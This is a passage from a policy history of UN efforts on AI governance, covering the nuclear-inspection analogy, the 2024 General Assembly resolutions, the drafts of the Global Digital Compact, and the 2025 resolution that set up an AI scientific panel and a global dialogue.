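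That suspicion has a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the Baruch Plan. This was a 1946 American proposal for states to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. In one of the works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers have reached a comparable understanding about AI.

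Commercial secrets are a separate obstacle. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information. AI companies would object for the same reason, and so would governments that regard those companies as strategic assets.

Some early supporters of international institutions were cautious for similar reasons. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an organisation that would set safety standards and help countries apply them, but they said only that it might monitor compliance. They thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", but that the major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

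That shared interest depends on governments agreeing about the danger, and in 2024 they did not. When states negotiated nuclear inspections, they had already seen what an atomic bomb could do, but the Advisory Body had no comparable event to cite for AI. Its staff surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024, and 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. But the organisers recruited respondents largely through their own networks, and "harms" could mean anything from fake news to weapons. The survey is therefore evidence of widespread worry among the experts, but not of agreement on the specific danger that inspectors would be meant to prevent.

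### After a violation

The IAEA cannot punish a country itself, but it can report the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Iran is the usual example of how unevenly this works. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Iran invested secretly in its nuclear programme from the late 1990s, and an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed the work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The agency's reports confirmed that Iran continued to comply for a while, but Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

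The inspectors missed the programme, and a single government later undid much of the settlement. But once inspectors had access, they could tell other countries whether Iran was keeping its commitments. The convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme, which defectors later revealed. Even imperfect inspection looks considerably better than relying on states to report themselves.

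The route through the Security Council would be worse for AI, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves and the process could be too slow. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2015 agreement, whereas companies train their largest models in months. Belfield would rely on regulators to halt undeclared training runs and on exporters to withhold chips, neither of which needs a Council vote. These measures could work quickly against a company or a country that buys its chips abroad, but would do little against a government that had its own supply and tolerated violations by its own companies.

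The Advisory Body also considered other ways to secure compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, works without a treaty. Its members review one another, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. The civil aviation agency is based on a treaty and audits safety, but countries enforce its standards by restricting access to their markets. An aircraft that meets the standards can fly from New York to Geneva without a fresh audit. The Advisory Body thought both could inspire rules for AI, but noted that civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are harder to tell apart than civilian and military aircraft. Reputation and market access would also do little to restrain a state that believed its security depended on advanced AI.

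Hatz and Belfield defend the nuclear analogy on different grounds. Hatz argues that it helps people think clearly about rivalry between powers, shows them which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. These are persuasive reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an AI inspectorate would work, and Hatz does not claim that they do. Belfield makes the stronger case for building one, but it depends on chips remaining scarce and on Washington and Beijing both wanting an inspectorate. The Advisory Body had reason to call the case unproven in 2024, though its members could have done more to test the hardware argument before setting the agency aside.

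### What Guterres endorsed

Guterres accepted the outcome without public complaint. In his video message for the launch, published as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he listed the body's seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a dialogue on governance, a standards exchange, a network for building skills and expertise, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN. He said, "I fully support these recommendations". He mentioned "immediate and long-term risks" but did not mention existential risk or an agency.

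The final report also lists what an international AI agency might do if governments ever created one, which allows a direct comparison.

| Possible task of an agency | Nearest recommendation of September 2024 | What an agency would add |
|---|---|---|
| Set and promote safety standards | The standards exchange keeps a register of standards and identifies gaps | Authority to issue standards of its own |
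| Monitor systems that could threaten peace or human rights | The scientific panel reports every year, and at other times on new risks | Continuous monitoring of particular systems |
| Receive and investigate reports of incidents | Governments may share incidents voluntarily at the dialogue | Investigators, and public reports on serious breaches |
| Verify that states keep their obligations | None | Inspection or some other form of checking |
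| Coordinate emergency response and remedies for harm | None | A standing capacity to respond |
| Promote peaceful uses | The network, the fund and the data framework | Little, apart from tying help to compliance |

The recommendations most resemble the IAEA's work in sharing the benefits of a technology, but they don't require countries that receive help to accept checks, as the IAEA does. A government could draw on the fund, attend the dialogue and read the panel's reports without letting anyone see its data centres. The AI office would support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General but would have no power over developers.

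In July 2023 Guterres had wanted an entity to run internationally agreed monitoring. In September 2024 he urged member states to "be bold" but backed a package with no monitoring powers. He may have judged that governments would refuse anything stronger, as the Advisory Body had told him. He called its report "not the end of our journey", and the Advisory Body had explicitly left room for an agency later. But governments went into the Summit of the Future that month without a proposal for inspections from either Guterres or the Advisory Body.

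## 2024: the first General Assembly texts on AI

On 17 January 2024, Guterres told business and political leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world seemed "powerless to act together" against "serious, even existential threats". The two he named were climate chaos and "the runaway development of Artificial Intelligence without guard rails" (United Nations, *Special Address to the World Economic Forum*, 2024). This was his most direct statement about AI so far, because he applied the word "existential" to AI by name and attributed the claim to nobody else. In the summer of 2023 he had reported what scientists and developers feared, and that September he had called "disruptive technologies" as a group an existential threat.

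Guterres still hedged, since "serious, even existential" leaves open how grave he thought the AI threat was, especially as he used the same phrase for climate change. He was also describing AI developed without guardrails, a narrower claim than saying AI threatens humanity whatever governments do. The World Economic Forum's summary, *Davos 2024* (2024), made him sound more certain by leaving out "serious, even" and starting the quotation at "existential threats".

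Guterres said little about how AI might threaten human survival. He said every new version of generative AI increased "the risk of serious unintended consequences". His examples were growing inequality, which the International Monetary Fund had just warned about, and companies that pursued profit with no regard for human rights, privacy or social impact. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. Most of the speech was about the climate, wars, debt and distrust between governments.

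Guterres recalled how governments had behaved "at times of existential peril in the past", when Cold War rivals agreed on arms control and set up nuclear hotlines. His proposals for AI were much less demanding. He asked governments to work with technology companies on "risk management frameworks for current AI development" and on monitoring and reducing future harms, and he wanted developing countries to have more access to AI. He said the UN would have "a central convening role" but did not mention an agency.

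Guterres blamed geopolitical divisions for the lack of an effective global strategy on AI. Yet over the next eight months the General Assembly adopted three texts on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and another by China. Governments agreed mostly on development, human rights and access to the technology.

### The resolution led by the United States

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on 21 March. The United States had circulated the draft ten days earlier with 54 other sponsors, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, South Africa and the United Kingdom, but not China or Russia. By the day of adoption, more than 120 other member states backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

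Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, introduced the draft. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, she noted the many existential challenges posed by AI and said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". The summary is not a verbatim record, so "existential" may not have been her exact word. The danger she went on to describe was AI-generated content that could distort political debate in a year of many elections. Like Guterres, she seems to have meant challenges well short of human extinction.

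The word does not appear in the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Governments did include a long paragraph on what could go wrong if people design or use AI badly or maliciously. It could:

- slow progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's seventeen aims for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and the environment;
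- widen the gap between countries that have digital technology and those that lack it;
- reinforce inequality and bias, and lead to discrimination;
- make reliable information harder to find;
- weaken human rights, including privacy;
- raise the risk of accidents and add to threats from "malicious actors".

Only the last item could cover a catastrophe, and governments did not say how serious an accident they meant. The word could cover anything from a crashed delivery robot to a system that nobody can switch off.

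The resolution applies only to AI "in the non-military domain". The exclusion removes some of the ways in which AI could kill very large numbers of people, such as its use in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It does not remove the danger that had alarmed the signatories of the extinction statement, because the companies building the most capable systems are civilian businesses selling to the public. Governments could have written about loss of control without touching military secrets. (The Assembly took up military AI separately in December 2024, in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a resolution that came through its disarmament committee.)

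On safety, governments agreed to many measures that AI researchers had been asking for. They encouraged one another to have systems tested and their risks reduced before release, and to enable users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and incidents afterwards. They also called for more investment in security and for developers to share information about risks, including those of "advanced" systems. But the wording for all of these measures is "encourages", and governments added that each should act where appropriate and in line with its own priorities. They set no threshold for a dangerous system and appointed nobody to check whether testing took place.

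In firmer language elsewhere in the resolution, the Assembly called on all member states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. A lawyer could argue that this covers extinction risk, because a system that might kill millions of people plainly endangers their right to life, and that governments have therefore already agreed that nobody should use such a system. The argument has two weaknesses. The call concerns the use of a system, whereas some of the scientists' fears are about what could happen while a company is still developing one. Each government also decides for itself which risks are undue.

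The Assembly "acknowledged the importance" of further discussion and looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report and the Global Digital Compact. It did not create an institution or ask for a report.

### The resolution led by China

On 1 July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, 78/311, also without a vote. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that it had more than 140 sponsors and American support. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called the American resolution "more general" and said that the new one focused on capacity-building, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, data and computing power to use and govern AI. He was "very appreciative" of the US role, but strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

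*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) faintly reflects that dispute. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that suits a country facing export and investment controls. But the American resolution had already used the same words. Each side could accept them because neither resolution names a practice that would count as discriminatory.

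In July, governments excluded military AI more emphatically than they had in March, writing that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". They also wrote less about harm. They reused the start of the March paragraph on badly designed or malicious AI almost word for word, but changed the statement that such systems "pose risks" to development, rights and information to "could pose potential risks and challenges", without listing any. The only specific harms they mentioned, later in the text, were racism, discrimination and other kinds of bias in algorithms.

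The resolution is not good evidence that China had retreated from safety. In July 2023 China's ambassador had told the Security Council that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments, and a resolution about training courses and shared laboratories was not an obvious place to repeat that. The Assembly also reaffirmed the March resolution, including its list of harms. Still, it is informative that China chose to write about access when it was free to write any AI resolution that nearly every country would support.

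The practical commitments were modest too. Governments encouraged richer countries to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owners free to refuse. They asked Guterres to report, at the session beginning in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity. He was to do this "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. Governments also supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, but did not extend that role to the oversight of AI.

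### Writing the Global Digital Compact

The negotiations on the two resolutions were short and covered a single subject. The Global Digital Compact took longer to negotiate and covered subjects ranging from rural broadband to hate speech. It was also the text in which governments would decide whether to create anything new for AI. Sweden and Zambia led the talks as co-facilitators, writing each draft and revising it after hearing from other governments.

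The first version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), known as the zero draft, was issued on 1 April. Its section on AI begins by stating that emerging technologies are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". The draft does not mention extinction, existential risk or loss of control, and it does not include an agency with powers to monitor or inspect, although the Advisory Body was still studying that idea. Governments therefore did not remove these ideas during the negotiations.

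The zero draft included a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a fund. The panel would have published assessments every six months and issued an "early warning" when necessary. Participants in the annual dialogue would have included experts from government AI safety institutes, which a few countries had begun to set up to test advanced models. Guterres would have created the fund under his own authority, with a target of 100 million US dollars in voluntary contributions at its launch in 2025.

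Six weeks later, the United Nations' first revision, dated 15 May, removed both the duty to give early warnings and the six-monthly timetable. The duty to warn was probably the most important deletion for anyone worried about severe risks. A panel that summarises published research once or twice a year may be useful, but this duty would have given it a reason to speak up between reports when a new model turned out to have an alarming ability.

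The co-facilitators strengthened other parts of the text in May. They allowed the panel to help develop "mitigation measures", so it might have advised governments on how to respond to a risk as well as on its size. They also replaced the dialogue with an annual "contact group" of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance. This version excluded civil society and companies, but it would have let safety specialists meet their foreign counterparts at the UN each year.

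The United Nations' second revision, dated 26 June, dropped all of that. The contact group became a dialogue again, this time among member states, about "shared understandings and emerging best practices", with no specified place for safety officials. The revision also removed the panel's work on mitigation and the fund's 100 million dollars. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), a comparison by an observatory that follows digital diplomacy, also notes that governments would now promote scientific "understanding" of AI instead of scientific "consensus". This was a smaller change, but governments would find a scientific consensus harder to ignore, although it is also harder to reach.

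The June text was stronger in some respects. It made the panel's reports annual, whereas the May text had set no timetable for them. It also added an aim that would commit governments to "robust human oversight of AI systems", which was close to what Guterres had been saying about human agency since 2023.

On 11 July the co-facilitators produced a third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), which they hoped would be the last. It removed the panel's duty to publish reports and no longer described the dialogue as "annual". The dialogue would now take place alongside existing UN conferences and include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Earlier drafts had committed governments to support compatible "safety standards as well as risk management", but this one committed them to share best practices and promote "common understanding". It kept a call for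 standards that "uphold safety", addressed to the organisations that write technical standards. Guterres would no longer set up a fund but would suggest ways of paying for capacity-building, which the Assembly would consider.

The table follows the three institutions from April to September.

| Version | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Reports every six months; early warnings if necessary | Annual; includes experts from AI safety institutes | Guterres creates a fund with a target of $100 million |
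| 15 May | Reports at no set interval; advice on mitigation | Annual contact group of government safety and governance experts | Fund with an initial $100 million |
| 26 June | Annual reports; no advice on mitigation | Annual, among member states | Fund, with no sum |
| 11 July | Assessments, but no required reports | Governments and others, alongside existing meetings; no set frequency | Guterres suggests financing options |
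| Adopted 22 September | As in July, with "Independent" added to its name | As in July | Guterres suggests voluntary options, taking account of the Advisory Body's proposed fund |

Some of the missing detail was only postponed, because from the zero draft onwards the co-facilitators planned a second negotiation, after the summit, on how the panel and dialogue would work. A government that disliked the phrase "annual reports" in June 2024 might have accepted it a year later, once it knew who would choose the experts. The missing references to early warning and safety institutes are different, because they described what the new bodies were for rather than how they would work.

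The description of the UN's own role also changed from draft to draft. The role was "central" in April, "vital" in May, "critical" in June and only "important" in July. But the July draft used a stronger verb. The first three drafts said the UN would support the governance of AI, and the fourth said it would help in "shaping" it. Delegations that objected to the stronger adjectives may have cared less about the verb, which arguably matters more.

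### Who asked for the changes

Sweden and Zambia issued every draft in their own names, so the drafts show what changed but not who requested it. A few records of the talks offer limited evidence. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* reports that at a meeting in early April, delegations preferred strengthening existing bodies to creating new ones. They were interested in the proposed fund but wanted to know what it would add and who would pay, which is consistent with the later removal of the 100 million dollars. Other governments liked the ambition of the first version. Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024) records that Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, was "encouraged" by its "comprehensive roadmap".

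In July, the co-facilitators put their third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text goes through unless a government objects before a deadline. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a blog analysis, reports that several objected by the 16 July deadline, including the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries.

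The countries on that list make up most of the UN's membership, and they disagree about almost everything in the compact, from control of data to the financing of development. So they very probably did not all want the same change, and AI may not have been the main problem for any of them. The objections do show that pressure to change the text did not come from a single great power alone. But most of the weakening of the AI section had already happened by then, and the final version, which governments adopted two months later, did not restore the earlier drafts' language on early warning or safety institutes.

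The blog also complains that the UN did not officially publish the July draft, which was leaked, and that organisations outside government had no further formal part in the talks. The UN has since added the draft to its *Global Digital Compact* page, beside the earlier versions.

### Adoption, and Russia's attempt to stop it

Leaders met in New York on 22 September for the Summit of the Future. They were there to consider the Pact for the Future, a declaration on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to Security Council reform, with the compact as an annex. Germany and Namibia, which had led the negotiations on the Pact, expected the Assembly to adopt it by consensus.

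Russia objected that morning. Sergey Vershinin, a deputy foreign minister, proposed an amendment stating that governments must direct the UN's work and that the organisation may not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria co-sponsored it. The UN Charter already prohibits such intervention. But accepting the amendment would have reopened a text that had taken many months to negotiate, and other delegations might have tried to win back concessions they had made.

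The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The seven votes against came from Russia, the amendment's five other sponsors and Sudan. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

African states led the motion, which was awkward for Russia because it often presents itself as a defender of developing countries against the West. Russia could still have asked for a vote on the whole Pact, but it would have lost that too, by a wide margin.

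Vershinin's amendment did not mention AI. Russia had told the Security Council in 2023 that it opposed supranational oversight of AI, and the amendment was consistent with that position, but the September 2024 text contained no such oversight. Governments had agreed only to read scientific assessments and hold discussions, so the amendment would have changed the meaning of the AI section very little.

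Two days after the Pact was adopted by consensus, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that his country dissented from it. His government was less than a year old and was much more hostile to the UN than its predecessor had been.

### What the adopted compact contains on AI

The final section on AI, the United Nations' *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, is close to the July draft. Its title refers only to AI, whereas the versions up to June had also covered "emerging technologies". Governments committed to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and left the rules for both to negotiations that began after the summit. They kept the aim of robust human oversight. They limited all of the compact's digital commitments to the non-military domain, as the two resolutions had done for AI.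 Companies and other organisations may endorse the compact.

In the compact, governments asked Guterres to develop voluntary financing options that took account of the Advisory Body's recommendation of a global AI fund, and to bring them to the Assembly, but they did not create the fund. This compromise confused some observers, and Euronews (2024) reported that the compact called on governments and private companies to contribute to a global AI fund. A UN official told Euronews that the compact was "the most comprehensive global agreement to date on digital cooperation". That is a fair description of its breadth, but on AI governments mainly promised to negotiate two institutions.

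Even so, those institutions were more than governments had offered before. The resolutions of March and July had left the UN's institutions unchanged. In the compact, all member states accepted for the first time that the UN should have a permanent body of scientists to assess AI's risks. The word "risk" stayed in the panel's description through every draft.

### Two sentences about grave danger

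Neither of two passages from September 2024 quite shows that governments had accepted the scientists' warning, though supporters of stronger action on AI can cite both as signs of acceptance.

Near the start of the Pact, governments declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, which shows that governments were willing to accept the word "existential". But the sentence does not name AI or any other danger. Governments go on to mention people's suffering and the possibility of "persistent crisis and breakdown". In the following paragraph, they present technology as a source of hope, saying that advances in science and innovation could bring a better future.

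The Pact's sentence on existential risks does not name AI but arguably includes it, since AI results from human choices and Guterres had called it one of two existential threats at Davos, alongside climate change. A government that shared his view could read the sentence that way. Another could have accepted it while thinking only of nuclear war and climate change, and nothing in the text rules out that reading. In the passage that deals directly with AI, on military uses, governments agree to keep assessing the risks but do not call them existential.

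The other passage is in the compact and is based on the opening of the zero draft's AI section. In it, governments recognise that emerging technologies are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This passage does cover AI, since AI is the emerging technology that has its own section in the compact. Governments also admit here that they do not fully understand the risks, which they seldom do in writing.

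The sentence became weaker between drafts. It described the risks as "yet unknown" in April but "not yet fully known" in the United Nations' first revision in May, which suggests that they are partly known. The co-facilitators also moved it from the AI section to the introduction. Readers who go straight to the AI section will now miss it, but more people read the introduction, which applies to everything after it.

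The next sentence changed more. Under the May text, governments would have recognised a "shared responsibility to anticipate and mitigate risks and to govern technology". In the United Nations' June text, they recognised a need "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight", and the final version has the same sense. Identifying a risk is easier than anticipating it, because governments can wait until it appears. A need is also weaker than a shared responsibility, because it is not assigned to anyone. However, human oversight is more specific than governing technology, and it is the part most relevant to a system that might escape control.

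The phrase "risks for humanity" can be read to include human extinction. It is broad enough, and nobody fully understood some of the risks that scientists had described in 2023. But governments tied their response to sustainable development and human rights, which are concerns throughout the compact, and people also speak of risks for humanity when they mean unemployment or surveillance. The wording shows at most that governments accepted that AI might hold dangers they could not yet describe, without saying that extinction might be among them.

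## 2025 to August 2026: governments create a scientific panel and a dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI without deciding who would choose the scientists or what the dialogue would produce. They negotiated these points from January to August 2025. Guterres supported the panel and the dialogue throughout, but in his main speeches on AI that year he spoke much more about poor countries' access to the technology than about threats to human survival.

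In February 2025, Guterres spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India hosted. In his speech, published as *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, he complained that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" while most developing countries were "left out in the cold". To prevent a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", he called for digital infrastructure, training and a network for building skills, and promised a report on voluntary financing. He also warned that AI's demand for electricity was straining the planet. He used neither "existential" nor "extinction" and did not discuss AI escaping human control. He mentioned danger only in general terms, asking for "global guardrails" and saying that the scientific panel would promote a common understanding of AI's risks and benefits.

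A year earlier in Davos, Guterres had called AI without guardrails a serious, even existential threat. He may have changed his emphasis in Paris because he now needed governments to support the panel, though the speech does not confirm this. He urged everyone there to support its creation "without delay", and most of the states that would decide on it were developing countries.

### The drafts of 2025

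Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations in New York. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, collected ideas from two consultations with governments and one with other groups. In this version, the panel would assess AI's capabilities and risks, watch for new developments and offer "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies. It could also start targeted research on gaps in countries' AI capacity.

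The duty to give early warnings was dropped within three weeks. Governments had already dropped a similar one from the Compact in May 2024.

*Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the first full draft, dated 19 March. The draft divided the panel into two committees. Guterres would appoint 20 experts to define the research areas and oversee everything the panel published, and the General Assembly would elect another 40 people to contribute. Guterres would have had a great deal of influence over the panel, since his appointees would have run it.

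The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked for the draft to state clearly that the panel "does not conduct new research" and would only distil existing knowledge (ICC, 2025). It also welcomed non-binding outcomes for the dialogue, because participants could then exchange experience instead of being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Governments ended up close to both positions, but not necessarily because of the ICC's advice. The UN's climate panel also works from published research, and many governments had their own reasons to avoid a negotiation.

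The most ambitious version came on 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it introduced a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and help choose the committee that appointed the panel's members. Supporters of an agency might have hoped to build on this standing body of governments for AI, although governments could also have used it to put pressure on the scientists.

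The 4 June draft of the resolution removed the Plenary. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that this draft also dropped the appointment committee and specified for the first time that the panel's annual report must be "non-prescriptive". Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, had seen important improvements in the May draft. Two weeks after the June draft, its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported serious concerns about whether the panel and the dialogue would fulfil their promise.

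Governments also kept changing their minds about whether the dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which went through several revisions, contains the wording of the later drafts.

| Version | What governments would agree on AI governance |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Nothing; the dialogue's co-chairs write a summary |
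| 15 May | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt when the dialogue meets in New York |
| 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the later review of the Compact |
| 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution before that review |
| 17 July | A negotiated declaration, which companies and others could also endorse |
| Adopted 26 August | "Common understandings" on priority areas, as an input to the review |

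The United Nations' draft of 24 June went furthest because it called for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which would have had the same standing as the resolutions of 2024. The draft of 17 July replaced the resolution with a declaration but still required "intergovernmental negotiations", which became "intergovernmental consultations" in August. Governments are still supposed to agree on something in 2027, but they no longer have to produce a document with a recognised status. The drafts do not show who asked for each change.

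### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as resolution 79/325. Its twelve numbered paragraphs cover the panel, the dialogue, funding and a future review.

Governments limited the resolution, and the work of both the panel and the dialogue, to the non-military domain. The panel therefore cannot assess how armies use AI, even if its members consider that the greatest danger. It can still study a civilian system that someone could use to attack a power grid or design a pathogen.

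Under paragraph 1, the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. These include one summary report a year, plus briefs on particular themes when the panel thinks them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can tell governments that a safety method doesn't work but should not tell them to ban the systems that depend on it. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

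The panel's freedom to publish briefs partly makes up for the lost early warnings. If a new model showed an alarming ability, the panel could write about it before its next annual report. But it would have no duty to do so, and any warning would still have to rest on existing research.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 set out how members are chosen. The Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, but the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after they are appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The nationality limit matters most for the United States and China, which have far more leading AI researchers than two places can represent. But it also means that governments that distrust either country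 can be fairly sure that country's experts do not control the panel.

Governments describe the dialogue as a platform to "discuss international cooperation" and share best practices, to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Their list of seven topics includes safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source software, and "robust human oversight". The list does not mention loss of control, though it could come up under safety or oversight.

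The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part. For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and draft a summary. The co-chairs of the second meeting also hold consultations on common understandings, and the results go to the review of the Compact.

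The resolution provides little money. Guterres must find staff for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on offices across the UN. Governments encourage states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. A technology company could therefore openly help pay for a panel that assesses its products, and without a guaranteed budget, the panel may find such an offer hard to refuse.

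Finally, governments may reconsider whether to continue both bodies during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

### The powers that an inspectorate would need

In June 2023, Guterres had praised the IAEA as a knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions. Resolution 79/325 covers the knowledge and leaves out the regulation. An agency that inspected AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material would need the power to:

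- require governments or companies to declare what they are building;
- visit data centres or examine models before their release;
- set safety standards and check whether developers meet them;
- report a breach to governments and to the Security Council.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue has any of these powers. The panel can ask a company for the results of its safety tests, but the company is free to refuse. Developers know the most about their newest systems, and if they keep a worrying result to themselves, the panel has no existing research on it to summarise.

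The IAEA's other main task, spreading the benefits of a technology, has a partial counterpart in paragraph 9, where governments stress that both bodies should help improve capacity-building. They also encourage UN agencies to use the results when assisting countries. As in the Advisory Body's 2024 proposals, countries that receive this help do not have to accept any checks in return.

### Adoption in August 2025

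The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* includes the statements that followed.

Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, above all capacity-building and meaningful participation in AI processes. He called for equitable access to AI and stressed the principle of sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. The EU had prioritized the panel's scientific independence and keeping the dialogue open to groups outside government.

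Both statements were about who takes part and on what terms. Neither, as summarised, contained any reference to catastrophic risk or any regret over the loss of the stronger provisions. The G77's emphasis is understandable because a country with few data centres and no large AI company can do little to make frontier models safer, but it can press for a share of the benefits.

The United States allowed the AI resolution creating the panel to pass without asking for a vote, although its diplomats were willing to stand alone on a minor text that same morning. They asked for a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

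### Two speeches in September 2025

The Security Council had discussed AI again in December 2024, and on 24 September 2025 South Korea convened another debate, which its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* quotes Guterres as saying that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

Guterres's examples were AI-assisted targeting in recent wars, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and fake videos that could derail diplomacy, though the sentence taken alone sounds like a warning about survival. He set four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, reliable information, and closing the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. He also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. He was concerned that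 people might hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Many AI researchers also fear that a machine could take over such decisions without anyone giving it that power, but that fear does not appear in Mishra's account.

Guterres ended by recalling that the world had dealt with nuclear arms and aviation "by agreeing to rules, building institutions". In July 2023 he had offered the Council the nuclear and civil aviation agencies as models for a new AI entity. This time he used the comparison only to argue that governments should act before it was too late, and the institutions he described were the panel and the dialogue.

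Yejin Choi, a Stanford researcher who also addressed the Council, worried that only a few companies and countries could build advanced AI. She urged governments to invest in smaller, more adaptable systems and said that the leading models performed poorly in many languages other than English. Guterres had raised similar concerns in Paris.

He launched the Global Dialogue the next day. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, he based international cooperation on three "pillars": policy, science and capacity. He said every country would have "a seat at the table of AI", opened the call for panel candidates, and announced consultations on a global fund for AI capacity. The speech does not discuss human survival, and its closest reference to human control is the phrase "effective oversight".

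Guterres also said the panel would be "the world's early-warning system". Governments had removed that function twice and given the panel a more limited one. He may have meant, reasonably, that good assessments serve as warnings. But listeners who hadn't read the resolution would have expected the panel to monitor new AI systems as they appeared and warn of dangers.

### The appointment vote

By February 2026 Guterres had a list of 40 people to recommend for the scientific panel. He said they came from more than 2,600 candidates, AP reported, after an independent review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. All three belong to the UN system, so the review was independent of governments and companies but not of the UN itself.

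The Assembly normally makes appointments like these without a vote, but on 12 February the United States asked for a recorded one. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, which is weak evidence of their views.

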